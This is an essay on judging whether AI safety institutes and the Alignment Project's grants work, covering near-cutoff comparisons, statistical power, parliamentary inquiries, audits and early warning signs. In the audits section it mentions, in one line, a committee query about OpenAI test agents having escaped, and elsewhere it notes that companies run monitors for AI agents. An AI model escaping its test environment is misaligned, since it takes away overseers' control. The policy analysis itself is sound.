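A grant programme is easier to evaluate than an institute because its rejected applicants can serve as a comparison group. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would overstate the programme's effect, since reviewers choose applicants who were likely to succeed anyway. A fairer comparison uses only applicants who scored close to the funding cutoff. If the last winner scored 71 and the first loser scored 70, the difference between them was probably luck. If, across many such pairs, the funded applicants' later results differ on average from those of the unfunded applicants, the grant is the most likely reason.

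Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used this method to study small companies that had applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition, and Howell compared companies on either side of the cut-off. A first grant of about $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also led to more patents and revenue. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had much less effect. The first grants helped most when a company was short of money, which may explain why Jacob and Lefgren found a much smaller effect among medical researchers, many of whom could apply for funding elsewhere.

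The method works badly when officials can depart from the ranking, because applicants on either side of the line are then no longer alike. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied a fellowship programme at the National Institutes of Health and concluded that researchers should be cautious about using the method to study federal science awards. They also found that reviewers' recommendations predicted later success better than programme staff's choices did. This is some evidence against letting officials overrule a panel, although it comes from fellowships for young scientists, not unusual projects in a new field.

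A funder can avoid the problem by drawing lots among the proposals near the funding cutoff. Reviewers then also don't have to choose between proposals scored 70 and 71, a difference too small for them to judge reliably. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded some small research grants by lottery since 2022.

### What 60 grants can reveal

The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals and turned down 41. Suppose that in three years, judges who do not know which teams received grants count a project as successful if another team has reproduced its main result or a developer has used it. Suppose also that half of the projects would have succeeded without a grant.

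Luck alone would make the two groups differ somewhat. The typical size of that difference, known as the standard error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/41)) ≈ 0.101

or about ten percentage points. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 28 points here. The grants would have to raise the success rate from 50% to 78%.

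A much smaller improvement could still be worth having. If the grants raised the success rate to 60%, they would produce six extra successes for £27 million, or £4.5 million each. The evaluator would have only about a 17% chance of detecting this improvement. If the evaluator observed success rates of 60% with grants and 50% without, the true effect could plausibly lie between a loss of ten percentage points and a gain of 30. That result wouldn't show whether the grants worked, but a hostile minister could easily present it as proof that they did nothing.

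| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 projects on each side of the line | 20 | 20 | 44 points |
| The whole shortlist | 60 | 41 | 28 points |
| Five rounds of the same size | 300 | 205 | 13 points |
| Eight rounds of the same size | 480 | 328 | 10 points |

The first row is the true near-miss comparison, but it can detect only a very large effect. Using the whole shortlist gives more precision but adds the clear winners and clear losers, who differ in more than luck. Several countries could reach the numbers in the last two rows sooner by pooling their results, but they would have to agree on a definition of success and keep every applicant's score. Scoring projects from zero to ten would also give more information than a yes or no.

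A larger sample does not remove every bias. AISI's researchers spent weeks improving the proposals that failed at the last stage, and some of those teams will have found other donors. Both would make the grants look less useful than they were. The evaluator also has to trace people who gave up, because a survey of active researchers alone would miss the harm to those who left. Young medical researchers who narrowly missed a major American grant were more likely than narrow winners to drop out of the system for good, but those who carried on later outperformed the winners.

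Success rates are also a poor way to judge a programme whose value comes from one great discovery. If one project in 60 produces nearly all the benefit, an evaluator will learn more by reconstructing how that project happened and asking whether anyone else would have paid for it.

### Audits and inquiries

The most substantial official inquiry so far was published on 18 November 2026 by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* calls AISI's work "invaluable" but warns that the work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and on access to talented people. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no compulsory reporting of incidents. The MPs were asking how Britain should govern AI, so their praise does not show what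 AISI achieved with its money.

In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The Commons science committee also wrote to the AI minister, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), to ask for an update on several issues, including the escape of OpenAI's test agents.

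In 2025 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, examined a related subject, grants from UK Research and Innovation. Its report, *UK Research and Innovation*, concluded that the funder and its ministry needed to define more clearly what they wanted research money to achieve, and that the funder needed better data on where the money went. A programme for AI safety could easily have the same faults.

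Recent work listed on the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page includes a study of research infrastructure and an audit of DSIT's accounts, but nothing specifically on AISI. An audit of accounts checks whether a department recorded its spending properly, not whether the spending worked. In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how federal agencies buy AI rather than the quality of CAISI's research.

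The independent commentators Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge AISI "highly effective", citing the vulnerabilities it found, the spread of its software and its success in hiring. This evidence does not show a measured fall in risk. They also report that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. An institute can therefore lose much of its usefulness for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, and a fair review would separate the effects of such disruptions from the quality of the work.

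The National Audit Office would be well placed to do such a review, because it has a legal right to see government papers. It could compare AISI's private advice with what ministers did next, and publish a judgement without revealing confidential details. It would need to borrow technical experts who had never worked for AISI or taken its grants.

### Early signs of failure

A proper evaluation takes years, but some warning signs appear within months.

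| Sign | Example from 2026 | What an official should check |
|---|---|---|
| A senior post stays vacant | NIST's director was still also running CAISI in November, four months after its last director resigned | Whether anyone has the authority to start new work |
| Results stay unpublished | CAISI's pause on public reports | How many tests the institute finished and how many it published |
| Companies already do the work | OpenAI and Anthropic now run their own monitors for AI agents | Whether new grants test and improve these monitors or merely repeat them |
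| A funding round disappears | The Alignment Project's second round, promised for the summer | Whether the money reached similar researchers some other way |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A vacancy may mean the government is waiting for an excellent candidate, and a funder may cancel a later round because it learned from the first to spend the money differently. Officials can guard against excuses by deciding in advance what would trigger a review, such as a research director's post staying empty for six months.

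Unpublished results are the hardest warning sign for outsiders to spot, because NIST's list of CAISI's published evaluations does not show what is missing. Unanswered questions are another warning sign. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that American policymakers rarely get briefings on AI security because too few experts are available to give them. One neglected question it cites is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. An institute could list the questions ministers ask, with the dates each was asked and answered. If the number of unanswered questions grew while the budget rose, ministers would have a reason to step in long before any study of grants was finished.
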